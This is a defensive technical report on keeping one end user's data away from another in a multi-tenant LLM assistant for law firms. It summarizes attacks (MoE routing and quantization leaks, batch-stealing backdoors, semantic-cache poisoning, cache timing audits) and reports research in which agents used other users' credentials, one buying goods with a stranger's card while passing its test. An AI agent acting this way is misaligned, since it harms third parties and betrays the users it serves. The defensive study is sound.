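An ordinary account can have 500 requests in progress on the model deepseek-v4-pro and 2,500 on deepseek-flash, counting all `user_id` values together. A runaway script at one firm could use up the assistant's whole allowance. If the developer obtains a higher limit for the account, DeepSeek also applies the 500 and 2,500 limits to each `user_id` separately and rejects requests above them. The script would then reach its own firm's limit first, leaving capacity for the other firms. Neither arrangement stops two firms from sharing a step when both are within their limits.

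No commercial API appears to document a way for an application to keep requests from different end users in separate batches. A developer whose contracts require this separation should ask the provider for a written commitment.

A dedicated deployment keeps other customers out of the batch but still mixes the developer's own users. Giving each firm its own deployment would separate the firms, but 40 firms would need 40 copies of the model.

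The application server could also delay one firm's request until an opposing firm's request finishes, so that the two never share a step. This might be practical for one pair of opponents, but each firm could then tell from its own delays when the other was using the assistant. That timing signal would be clearer than the one the delay removed.

### Answers that change with the batch

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101.

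The batch can affect this order. An engine can choose among several kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the processor. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the engine chooses partly by the number of tokens in the batch, and that two kernels may round the same sum differently. These differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

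Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems on SGLang with its standard settings. Changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of them, or 2.5%. The model always picked the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the difference. Horace He and others had described the problem in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), they call varying load "the primary reason nearly all LLM inference endpoints are nondeterministic".

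A cache hit can also change rounding, because it changes which tokens the engine processes together, so in principle someone could detect a hit from an answer's wording as well as its timing. Partition keys prevent this exposure between firms.

Batching occasionally changes whether a model refuses a request. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested three small models, reviewed the changed answers by hand, and estimated that about 0.16% of results had really changed. Across 15 models, the rate before such review ranged from zero to 2.39%, and more answers turned into refusals than the reverse. A separate test found that which other requests were in the batch had no overall effect. But it could detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only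 22% of cases.

For the intake assistant, this is mainly a reliability problem. Engines choose kernels by sizes, such as the number of tokens, not by what the text means. Norvale's lawyers could at most infer that the load had changed, and would have no practical way to push another firm's answer towards a particular result.

Batch-invariant computation removes these differences. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of its position in the batch or what else is in it. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta version of such a mode, which an operator turns on for a whole server. Kadadekar reran 55 test cases in which batching had seemed to change the result. With vLLM's normal settings, 22 changed again, and in the batch-invariant mode none did.

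The main objection to requiring consistent output has been that it slows inference. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed consistent output forced its whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. Xin and colleagues measured the consistent modes of vLLM and SGLang at roughly 1.7 to 10 times the normal time per output token, and their own system, Detent, at 1.04 to 1.17 times.

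DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels for its own models with little loss of speed, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company presents them as an aid to debugging and consistent training, not as a promise to API customers.

### Designs that let one request affect another's content

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain several networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. To avoid overloading experts, some implementations limit how many of a batch's tokens each one processes. Tokens above the limit skip that expert or go to another. One user's tokens can therefore fill an expert's limit and keep out another user's tokens.

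*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) demonstrated this on Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer. Mixtral doesn't limit how many tokens each expert accepts by default, so the researchers added a limit of 38 of the batch's 96 tokens. The victim's prompt asked for the sum of 1 and 1, and the attacker supplied the other seven prompts in the batch. The attacker changed those seven at random, keeping the changes that helped, until the prompts crowded out one of the victim's tokens and the most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. The attack failed once each expert could accept half the batch.

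*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) went further and extracted another user's prompt. The attack depends on expert-choice routing, in which each expert ranks all the tokens in the batch and accepts a fixed number from the top. The attacker fills an expert until one place remains, then submits the known part of the victim's prompt followed by a guess at the next token. A correct guess ties with the victim's token, so their order in the batch decides which one gets the last place. The attacker runs the batch twice, in opposite orders. If the guess gets the place only when it comes first, it is correct.

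In tests, this attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words letter by letter, with up to about 100 queries per letter on average. Confirming a complete guess took two queries, which would be practical for Norvale's list of six names. But Yona and colleagues used only two layers of Mixtral and replaced its normal routing. To reconstruct a message, the attacker also has to work out which experts handled each guess. With D layers of N experts there are 2ᴰᴺ possibilities, which is 65,536 for two layers of eight experts and 2²⁵⁶ for 32 layers. They considered the attack infeasible against real systems.

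A content leak doesn't always require a mixture of experts. Quantization saves memory and time by storing numbers less precisely, and dynamic quantization chooses the scale from the numbers in use at that moment. In the eight-bit version, the step between neighboring values is:

α = (max − min) / 255

Some software rounds numbers using one scale for the whole batch. Suppose an attacker's numbers range from −1 to 1, and 0.5 is rounded to 0.502. If another user's request adds a 9 to the batch, the rounding steps become five times as large, and the attacker's 0.5 becomes 0.510. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used such differences in *Quantamination* to recover 99.6% to 100% of another user's tokens in batches of two requests. Computing a separate scale for each token removes the leak.

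*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker who can edit a model's sequence of operations before deployment can make it copy data between requests in the same batch whenever a prompt contains a secret trigger. The attacker can then receive another user's answer or replace it. A variant that made the model repeat the victim's prompt succeeded in 93% to 100% of tests on three small models, using the most effective layer of each.

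| Attack | What the model or server must do | What the attacker needs | Batch placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Set a low limit for each expert | Numerical output scores | The attacker supplies all the other requests, and the victim's comes last |
| Yona and colleagues | Use expert-choice routing | A copy of the model and output scores | The attacker sets the order and repeatedly shares a batch with the same message |
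| Foerster and colleagues | Use one scale for the whole batch | Output scores and knowledge of the model | The attacker and victim generate tokens in the same steps |
| Küchler and colleagues | Run a sabotaged model | The ability to alter the model before deployment | Any shared batch |

### How far these assumptions hold in current services

On a hosted API, the provider's scheduler decides where each request runs. Norvale's lawyers could send many requests and hope to share a batch with the paralegal, but they couldn't set the order or make the paralegal's message run again. A ten-turn interview sends its opening message ten times, far fewer than the repetitions Yona and colleagues needed for a single word.

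Three of the attacks also require output scores, such as the probability the model gave to each token. Some APIs return these to the application server. The intake assistant's users don't need them, so the developer should not request them or pass them to the browser.

The assumptions about routing are harder to check, because companies that keep their models private rarely explain how they route tokens. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, by default sets no limit on how many tokens each expert processes. But *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes adding limits and dropping the excess tokens to make such models faster. A provider could therefore introduce the condition that Hayes and colleagues needed without visibly changing its API.

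Batch-invariant kernels alone would not solve this. Xin and colleagues guarantee consistent output only if each answer already depends mathematically on its own request alone. That condition fails if a limit makes users' tokens compete for experts, or if the whole batch shares one scaling factor.

A developer who runs an open model should also check that its quantization mode uses a separate scale for each token. Foerster and colleagues found that vLLM's online FP8 mode, a common way to fit a model into less memory, used one scale for the whole batch by default, and that SGLang offered this as an option.

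The developer should also get the model from its original publisher, because backdoors are most likely to enter through copies that third parties convert and republish. Küchler and colleagues built a tool that traces whether one request's data can reach another's output, and ran it on 1,680 model files from a public collection. The tool proved 361 free of such leaks at the input sizes tested and found leaks in 269. All the leaks came from dynamic quantization and appeared to be unintended.

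### Ranking the effects for the intake assistant

Delays are the most plausible effect. The assistant's users compete for capacity whenever the service is busy, so a large upload at one firm may slow an interview at another. The application therefore needs per-firm request limits, but Norvale's lawyers could learn almost nothing about a client from these delays.

Batch-dependent answers are the second concern. They probably occur regularly on a standard engine, though few would change the meaning of an interview summary. The danger is greater for conflict checks, where a different answer could cause the firm to miss a conflict. The developer should use ordinary code to match names against the firm's records and not rely on the model's answer alone.

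Extracting or altering another firm's content is by far the least plausible risk on a hosted API, although it would do the most harm. It becomes a practical concern if the developer runs a model of uncertain origin or an engine that uses one quantization scale for the whole batch. The developer should fix either problem before any client uses the assistant. On a hosted service, Norvale's lawyers would have a much easier route to another firm's content through an unpartitioned cache.

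## Keeping conversations, memory and stored answers apart

A shared prompt cache gives Norvale's lawyers only clues about other people's text, such as a faster answer or a token count. The application's own storage holds the actual text of conversations, notes and stored answers. If the application's code fetches the wrong item, one firm can read another's text directly, even if every request carries the right partition key.

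The intake assistant could mix up six kinds of state. Each needs an owner, which the server takes from the login and checks on every read and write.

| State | What should own it | Usual mistake | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The session and its user | Requests share a variable or a connection | A user sees an unfamiliar chat title |
| Stored responses and conversations | The user recorded next to each identifier | The server fetches any identifier the browser sends | Changing an identifier opens someone else's interview |
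| Long-term memory | The user or firm | A note loses its owner when software rewrites it | The assistant mentions a fact the user never gave it |
| Retrieval index | The firm or matter | A search covers every firm's documents | An answer quotes a file the firm never uploaded |
| Tool credentials | The user who is asking | Everyone acts through one account | A change appears in the wrong account |
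| Semantic response cache | The firm, or the user if answers differ by user | The lookup compares only the questions | An instant answer contains names the user never typed |

### Conversation history

The server has to find the right history for every new message. It should search by both the session identifier and the user's identity, then check that the record it receives belongs to that user.

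That second check would have stopped the best-documented leak of this kind. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the problem to redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's server used to read user data from Redis, a fast in-memory database. The library kept a pool of reusable connections, and each request sent its query over one of them and then read the reply. If the server cancelled a request between those two steps, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request to use it read that reply. Usually the data had the wrong type and caused an error, but when the type matched, the server accepted another user's record as valid.

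At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a change that caused a spike in canceled requests. Besides chat titles, the bug may have shown some users the first message of someone else's new conversation. It may also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards. OpenAI believes very few people's data reached someone else. The company took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and added checks that data from Redis matches the user requesting it.

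More recently, Meta's AI agent Muse sent users chats that seemed meant for other people, according to internal company posts described in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). These posts are weaker evidence than a company's published diagnosis, and they don't show whether the cause was similar to ChatGPT's.

A month earlier, Meta had suspended Muse's chat-sharing feature after researchers accessed 6,800 shared conversations, some with internal company documents (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). Because those conversations had gone through a sharing feature, this failure differed from one user's session appearing in another's.

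Developers also reported in June 2026 that Claude's API had returned other users' outputs during an outage. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话* (2026), collected these reports but treated the leak as unconfirmed.

### Stored conversations and the limits of an API key

If the intake assistant stores its interviews on OpenAI's servers, each one has an identifier, which the browser may send back when a paralegal reopens the interview. Suppose one of Norvale's lawyers gets the identifier of another firm's interview, perhaps from a forwarded link or a support ticket, and puts it in a request. The developer's server adds its API key and forwards the request to OpenAI, which returns the interview because the key is valid and has permission to read it.

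The provider and the application have to check different things:

provider: project(key) = project(object)

application: owner(object) = user(login)

The first condition holds for every end user, because they all use the developer's key. Only the application has the information needed to check the second. OpenAI's *Conversations* describes a conversation object with four fields: an identifier, a creation time, metadata and a type. None of these fields records which end user owns the conversation. The developer can put a firm's identifier in the metadata, but OpenAI describes metadata as a place for additional information, not as a way to control access.

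OpenAI's *Assistants API deep dive* explains most clearly who can read such objects, though it covers an older interface that OpenAI tells developers not to use for new work. Conversations in that interface belong to a project, and anyone with API key access to the project can read or write them. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers record which identifiers each end user may access and check that record before fetching anything.

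The newer Responses API has the same gap. According to Microsoft's *Building Secure, Multi-User AI Workflows with the Responses API*, anyone with a response's identifier can retrieve the response by default, because the API doesn't check who is asking. In Microsoft's example, a gateway in front of the API compares the user with the response's recorded owner and blocks the request if they differ. The sample code reads the user's name from a header, which is fine for a demonstration. In production the name should come from the login token, because a caller could put any name in a header.

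The check also has to cover requests that use `previous_response_id` to continue an earlier exchange. If the server checks ownership only when it displays an old interview, Norvale's lawyer could submit the stolen identifier with the message "Summarize what we have discussed so far." The model would then describe the other firm's interview in what looks like an ordinary answer.

Stored responses also appear in OpenAI's dashboard, where the developer's staff may be able to read them. The developer can avoid both problems by turning storage off and keeping the history in its own database, though that database needs the same ownership check.

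*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, builds the ownership check into the database command that changes a record. The command changes the record only if both its identifier and its owner match. The software returns the same error whichever is wrong, so an intruder can't learn which identifiers exist. This is safer than fetching the record and then checking its owner, because a later programmer can't forget the check.

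### Services that accept an end-user identifier

Some services let the application identify the end user. When a developer creates a session in ChatKit, OpenAI's ready-made chat component, a required `user` value determines which other objects the session can reach. OpenAI describes it as a free-form string, so the developer's server has to supply the correct value.

Microsoft Foundry has an optional header, `x-ms-user-isolation-key`, which limits stored responses, conversations and sessions to one end user, according to Microsoft's *Retrieve a model response*. For hosted agents, which run on Microsoft's machines, its effect depends on a setting. Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions* describes two modes:

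- In the default mode, Foundry takes the key from the caller's Entra token, which comes from Microsoft's login system, and ignores the header.
- In header mode, Foundry uses the value in the header and rejects session requests without one.

The default works well if each end user signs in to Foundry directly. But the intake assistant's server would normally call Foundry under its own identity, so all 1,000 users would have the same key. If the server sent a different header for each user in the default mode, every request would succeed but the headers would have no effect. Header mode suits this application better. However, Foundry doesn't check whether the header value belongs to the person making the request, and Microsoft warns that the key is "not an authentication or authorization mechanism".

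A service can also check ownership at the wrong level. In Doubleword's *dwctl 8.49.1*, a control panel that companies can host themselves, the code for retrieving a response compares the response's creator with the owner of the API key. If an organization owns the key, the check keeps other customers out but succeeds for every end user of the intake assistant.

### Long-term memory

Many assistants save facts from one session for use in later ones. A paralegal might tell the intake assistant that her firm doesn't take cases against hospitals, and the application might save this as a note. Notes about the firm's practice, like this one, can belong to the firm, but her personal preferences should belong to her.

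Notes are most likely to lose their owner when software processes them. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug in a memory system that extracts facts from messages. A user called Alice writes that she is meeting Mallory at 3 p.m. Her message carries her identifier, but the extraction step creates a new record without one. The system treats a record with a blank owner as "system memory", so every user can read about Alice's appointment. The developers found the bug before it affected anyone outside and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner from the original message. Any step that summarizes, merges or translates notes could make the same mistake, so a memory system should reject a note with a blank owner unless the developer has explicitly marked it as shared.

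User isolation may also be off by default. According to Agno's *Per-User Data Isolation*, the Agno agent framework separates sessions and memories by user only if the developer sets `user_isolation` to true. Its authorization feature controls which operations a caller may perform, but not which records those operations can reach. A developer who turns on only authorization could require every paralegal to log in and still let them read one another's notes.

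Even a system with clear rules may not apply them everywhere. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory service that divides agents into groups and gives each agent a trust level. Reading another group's records required level 2, but an agent at level 1 could fetch one by its identifier, although the service had identified the requesting agent. Search was also only partly filtered, and about 44% of attempts to find another group's record succeeded. The team fixed the fetch path the next day, and none of 36 new attempts succeeded.

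### Retrieval indexes

A retrieval index lets an application find relevant passages in a large collection of documents. Software turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and the application adds them to the prompt. Closeness doesn't depend on who uploaded a document, so if 40 firms' files are in one index, a question about unpaid overtime will return the best passages on the subject from any of them.

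*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with stored logins. The researchers put 763 logins from 99 simulated users into one memory and retrieved five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, the notes included another user's login. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only separate stores for each user eliminated the problem.

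*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes experiments in which each of three barriers blocked this kind of leak by itself: separate stores, a search filter based on the owner, and an ownership check on the results. But a filter is easy to leave out of one search function. A product called AgentMemory failed to keep users apart in the tests described in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026). According to a later bug report, its shared search function lacked a filter.

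The application should apply the filter during the search. If it retrieves the five closest passages from all firms and then discards those that belong to other firms, it may have nothing left. In tests by So and colleagues, a filter used a language model to work out who owned each retrieved note. It stopped the misuse but left the agent without any notes in 44 to 48 of 60 tasks. The model identified the owner of only 69% of unlabelled notes, and of none where the username was a phone number. The application therefore needs to record the owner when it stores a passage, while it still knows who uploaded it.

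### Memory that users share on purpose

An agent that keeps a separate memory for each user can't apply what it learned from one user when it helps another. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shares general experience but keeps each user's preferences in a separate channel. On all four models tested, it completed more tasks than agents with only their own user's memory. Sharing helped most when a user had little relevant experience of their own, so a firm that had just started using the intake assistant would probably benefit most.

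When users share an agent's memory or context, one user's instruction can wrongly change the answers another user gets. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o on two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace. One user gave the agent a reasonable instruction, such as treating "last year" as the past 12 months, and the agent saved it in shared memory or context. Another user then asked a related question in which "last year" meant the calendar year. The researchers chose only questions that the agent answered correctly without the first user's instruction, and ran each pair three times. The earlier instruction changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset.

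These rates aren't estimates of how often the problem occurs in normal use, because the researchers deliberately paired instructions with questions whose answers those instructions could spoil. GPT-4o is also an old model. But the mistakes are hard to notice, since the second user often gets a plausible wrong answer. Suppose one law firm tells the intake assistant to check conflicts only against current clients. If that instruction enters shared memory, another firm's check may omit its former clients without warning.

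Yang and colleagues also had a language model remove personal conventions from each exchange before saving it. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, where the shared state consisted of conversation. On one of the hospital databases, the rate fell only from 71% to 33%. The memory there included program code, which could preserve a convention after the model had removed it from the text.

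Removing private facts automatically is also difficult because the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test that plants personal details in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-finished loan application, and checks whether they reach another user's memory. The test's privacy labels come from a survey of real people and reflect these differences, so a fixed list of forbidden topics would fail it. For the intake assistant, the safest shared memory is one the developer writes without any text from the firms' interviews.

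### Tool credentials

An agent that files documents or books appointments needs credentials for other services. If every firm's requests use the same credential, the other service can't tell the firms apart, just as the model provider can't. Each action should use a token that belongs to the person who requested that action. The server should attach the token when the tool runs and keep it out of the prompt, where the model could repeat it or choose the wrong one.

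This can work in testing and fail after deployment. A post on Microsoft's question-and-answer site describes an agent that calls a separate tool server. When a developer runs the agent on their own computer, the tool server receives the developer's identity and can apply their permissions. Once the agent runs as a hosted service, the tool server receives only the agent's identity, whoever is using the agent. Microsoft's comparison of login methods for tool servers (2026) lists shared keys as suitable for internal tools that a whole organization may use, which doesn't describe a case-management system with 40 firms' files.

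So and colleagues studied what agents do when credentials end up in shared memory. With normal retrieval, the agents rarely used another person's login, even though they often saw one. DeepSeek's model used one in either 0 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on the wording of the notes. In a harder case, the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with someone else's and didn't label its owner. Each of the seven models tested used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15.

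Naming the owner in each note, with the notes otherwise identical, reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. An added instruction to use only the requester's credentials helped much less, lowering one model's count from 31 to 25 of 35 runs. But labels help only if they are correct. When So and colleagues wrote the requester's name next to someone else's login, two models used that login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs, and in 32 and 30 with a different layout. The researchers therefore recommend labels as a second layer behind access control.

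An agent can complete a task successfully while using the wrong account. In 29 runs, three of the models passed the official test while using another user's credentials. One agent bought the requested earbuds with a stranger's saved credit card.

### Semantic response caches

A semantic response cache stores complete answers. It turns each new question q into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions. If an earlier question p is similar enough, the application returns p's answer without calling the model:

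return the stored answer if sim(q, p) ≥ τ

Unlike a prompt cache, a semantic cache can match a new question to an earlier one with different wording and return its stored answer. The threshold τ determines how close the two questions must be to match.

Some of those answers will be wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, derive a minimum for the share of hits that are false:

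P(wrong answer | hit) ≥ 1 − P(stored answer is right) / P(hit)

If the cache answers 40% of questions but its stored answers would be right for only 30%, at least a quarter of the hits are wrong. Lowering the threshold saves more money by producing more hits, but eventually all the extra hits are mistakes. In a cache shared by law firms, few of one firm's stored answers are right for another, because most depend on the first firm's clients.

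An attacker can also cause false hits. Zhang and colleagues built a program that adds a string of text to a malicious request and adjusts the string until the request's embedding is close to that of a question someone else is likely to ask. The attacker sends the request, and the application caches the answer. When another user asks the expected question, they receive the answer to the attacker's request. The attacker doesn't need access to the application's embedding model, because they can use a publicly available one instead. In a test with 4,185 malicious prompts, the attack had a hit rate of 86%. Against agents that reused cached tool calls, the rate was 90.6%.

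Many defenses look for suspicious questions, such as ones with unnatural wording. *LaCache* (2026) relies on the fact that attackers fully control their question but have much less control over the model's answer. If two assumptions about questions and answers hold, it can detect, with high probability, any attack that produces an answer with a different meaning. The intake assistant can defend against outsiders more simply by giving every firm its own semantic cache, so that Norvale's lawyers can plant answers only in their own.

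### One request through two caches

Suppose the developer has given each firm a partition key for the prompt cache and tested it. To save money, the developer later adds a semantic cache in front of the model, with a threshold of 0.90 and no separation between firms. At 10:00, the paralegal at Reyes's firm asks, "Are there any conflicts involving Norvale Freight?" At 10:20, one of Norvale's lawyers, checking for conflicts before taking on more work from the company, types, "Do we have any conflicts with Norvale Freight?"

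| Stage | Reyes's firm, 10:00 | Norvale's lawyers, 10:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Server identifies Reyes's firm | Server identifies Norvale's lawyers |
| Semantic cache | No similar question, so a miss | Similarity of 0.96, so a hit |
| Prompt | Server adds the firm's client records | Server builds no prompt |
| Partition key | Server sends the firm's own key | Server computes no key |
| Answer | "Yes. Dana Reyes consulted the firm on Monday about a claim against Norvale Freight." | The same sentence |

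Norvale's lawyers don't have to test six names or time anything, because the name is in the answer. The partition key worked as intended at 10:00 but wasn't used at 10:20, because the request never reached the model. The provider's logs therefore don't include the second question, and a test of the prompt cache would still pass. The only evidence is in the application's own records, which show an answer without a matching call to the provider.

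Raising the threshold wouldn't solve this. Two firms can type exactly the same question, with a similarity of 1, and need different answers. The lookup has to compare the owner as well:

return the stored answer if firm(q) = firm(p) and sim(q, p) ≥ τ

The server should identify the firm from the login and restrict the search to that firm's entries before it compares any questions. If a firm keeps some of its lawyers away from a matter, the server should also restrict the search by matter.

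Even a correctly separated semantic cache is a poor choice for conflict checks. A firm that takes on a new client at 10:05 may get an outdated answer at 10:10, and the cache may match a question about "Norvale Freight" to a stored answer about "Norvale Foods". The developer could limit the cache to questions whose answers depend on neither the firm nor the day, such as how to export an interview. All 40 firms could safely share those answers.

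## Testing whether two users are kept apart

A developer can test whether stored conversations and notes are kept apart by saving an unusual word under one test login and searching for it under another. A shared prompt cache is harder to test because it never puts one user's words into another's answer. The developer has to create a cache entry under one identity, look for signs of it under a second, and rule out other explanations for those signs.

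Researchers developed the method to check the boundaries between a provider's customers. With some changes, it also works for two end users of one application.

### The basic audit

The tester plays both parts with two accounts of their own, so the audit never touches anyone else's prompts. Each round has three requests:

1. The second account sends a random prompt that nobody has sent before. This gives a baseline for a cache miss.
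2. The first account sends a different random prompt, which the service may cache.
3. The second account sends a prompt that starts the same way as the first account's.

If the accounts share a cache, the third request should get a faster answer than the first or report cached tokens.

Fahey used this order in CacheProbe. The prompts were strings of single letters separated by spaces, because most tokenizers count a letter and its space as one token. Each prompt had 4,096 tokens. The third request copied the first 3,891 tokens (95%) and changed the rest, to imitate an attacker who knew only part of a prompt. Every request asked for one output token, so the total response time was close to the time to first token.

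Two prompts of random letters, drawn from an alphabet of 26, agree on their first 16 tokens with a probability of 26⁻¹⁶, or about 2 in 10²³, so a match of thousands of tokens must come from the other account's prompt. Ordinary text could match because a stranger or an earlier test might have sent it. Each round also needs new prompts, because the third request leaves its own copy in the cache.

Interleaved sampling means alternating baselines and probes instead of measuring all of one and then all of the other. In Abu Bakar's tests of one server, with real users but no added load, Cohen's d for the difference between hits and misses was 1.13 in one experiment and 0.30 in another run later in the day. If a tester had measured all the baselines at one of those times and all the probes at the other, the change in traffic could have looked like a shared cache or hidden one. Abu Bakar later interleaved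 three levels of load but always ran them in the same order, so their position in that order could have affected the results. In the basic audit, the tester can avoid this by choosing at random whether the baseline comes first or last in each round.

### Reading the token count and the response times

The cached-token count is the easier signal to read. Fahey counted a request as a hit if the count exceeded 90% of the tokens in the shared opening, and treated caching as detected if more than half the requests were hits.

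Response times need a statistical test, because they vary even when nothing is cached. Fahey used the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of requests answered within t seconds. The test finds the largest gap between the two groups:

D = max over t of |F_probe(t) − F_baseline(t)|

If 70% of the probes but only 30% of the baselines get an answer within 0.4 seconds, D is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. One extremely slow request can distort an average but hardly changes D. The test then calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both groups had the same distribution.

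Fahey reported sharing on timing evidence only if p was below 10⁻⁸, one in a hundred million. Scientists often accept 0.05, but at that level about one in 20 tests of perfectly isolated accounts would wrongly report sharing. The strict threshold has a cost. With n requests in each group, the p-value is approximately:

p ≈ 2e^(−nD²)

With 250 pairs, the test detects a shared cache only if D reaches about 0.28. It will therefore usually miss a cache that serves fewer than 28% of the probes, even if every hit is instantaneous.

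Such a strict threshold suits a researcher who is about to name a company in public. The developer of the intake assistant has more to lose from missing a leak than from repeating a test, so they could rerun the test with new prompts whenever the p-value is below 0.01.

### The 2024 audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, describe the 2024 audit that found cache sharing between separate customers at 7 of 17 providers. They distinguished three tiers:

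- **Same user:** one user sends both prompts, which shows whether the service caches at all.
- **Same organization:** two users in one customer's account send them.
- **Global:** two users in different organizations send them.

Tests detected caching for the same user at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI, shared cache entries globally, so users within one organization could also reach each other's entries.

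The first account sent its prompt once, five times or 25 times before the second account tried it. Repetition gives the second account a better chance of reaching a machine that holds the cached entry. The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for faster answers, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.

At least five providers made changes after the audit, and Fahey writes that most now limit sharing to one account or organization. The audit's findings on who shares what are therefore out of date.

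It also missed at least one cache, DeepSeek's, which Song and colleagues detected by timing long documents.

The intake assistant's users all fall into the same-user tier because they share the developer's key. A provider could therefore pass the audit at the other two tiers and still let Norvale's lawyers probe another firm's uploads.

### Sharing through OpenRouter

The gateway OpenRouter normally calls providers with its own credentials, so a provider that isolates organizations from each other treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organization. Fahey tested whether those customers shared caches.

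The tests ran from November 12 to December 8, 2025, on one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Fahey sent requests directly to the provider, through OpenRouter with its default credentials, or through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider key. On each route, Fahey tested one account in both roles and then two separate accounts, which made six combinations per provider and 18 in total. Fahey collected 250 pairs of measurements for each combination. Fahey also told OpenRouter which provider to use, so that it could not send the two accounts to different companies.

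The table gives the p-value from the timing test and whether the provider reported cached tokens.

| Route and accounts | OpenAI | Groq | Fireworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, one account | 0.13, reported | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹, reported | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹, none |
| Direct, two accounts | 0.69, none | 0.0083, none | 0.61, none |
| OpenRouter default, one account | 0.0045, reported | 0.0024, reported | 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, none |
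| OpenRouter default, two accounts | 0.61, reported in 4.8% | 0.0017, reported in 100% | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, none |
| Own provider key, same key | 0.29, reported | 0.40, reported | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁷, reported |
| Own provider keys, different keys | 0.16, none | 0.69, none | 0.61, none |

Fahey found no sharing between accounts that called the providers directly. Two accounts using OpenRouter's default credentials shared a cache at all three providers, based on timing at Fireworks and reported token counts at Groq and OpenAI. Groq's 100% may cover only the requests that returned a token count. The sharing disappeared when each customer used their own provider key.

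Fahey concludes that the shared credentials cause the problem. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) object in *KeyPooling* that the arrangements also differed in other ways, such as capacity and scheduling, so the comparison shows a leak but not its cause. They tested five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, changing one part of a request's identity at a time. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. With a shared credential, all five let one customer read another's cache entries at both providers. These results support Fahey's explanation and show that the problem is not specific to OpenRouter.

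### OpenRouter's response

Fahey reported the finding to OpenRouter on November 14, 2025, and sent a draft of the paper on December 12. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, but did not respond when Fahey sent an invitation. It does not appear to have announced a fix.

Three weeks before the first report, OpenRouter published a blog post by Clark (2025), *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?* Clark argued that automatic caching doesn't count as data retention, because providers store tensors for a short time and not the text. OpenRouter therefore accepts endpoints with automatic caching as "zero data retention". Clark did not discuss whether one customer's request could reuse another's cache entry, and a customer who selects only "zero data retention" endpoints may still share a cache with strangers.

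OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching*, as of June 2026, describes a feature that keeps each conversation with the same provider. The feature tracks conversations by account, but it only chooses the provider and does not divide that provider's cache. The guide does not promise separation between customers. The feature can also mislead a tester who doesn't fix the provider, because two accounts sent to different providers will miss each other's cache entries even if neither provider separates customers' entries.

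Sun and colleagues published a broader test of OpenRouter in August 2026. They selected models by the number of tokens customers sent them each week, without regard to the results, and covered 80.5% of the eligible volume. On 12 of the 28 models, which carried 33.7% of the volume, one account could read cache entries created by another. The other 16 may not be isolated either, since a request can miss the cache for many reasons.

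On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues also reconstructed a planted text one position at a time. They recovered eight positions in a row, a total of 16 bits, or one of 65,536 possible combinations. This is far less than a paragraph of an interview, but it shows that reconstruction is possible outside a laboratory server.

### Using one's own provider key at a gateway

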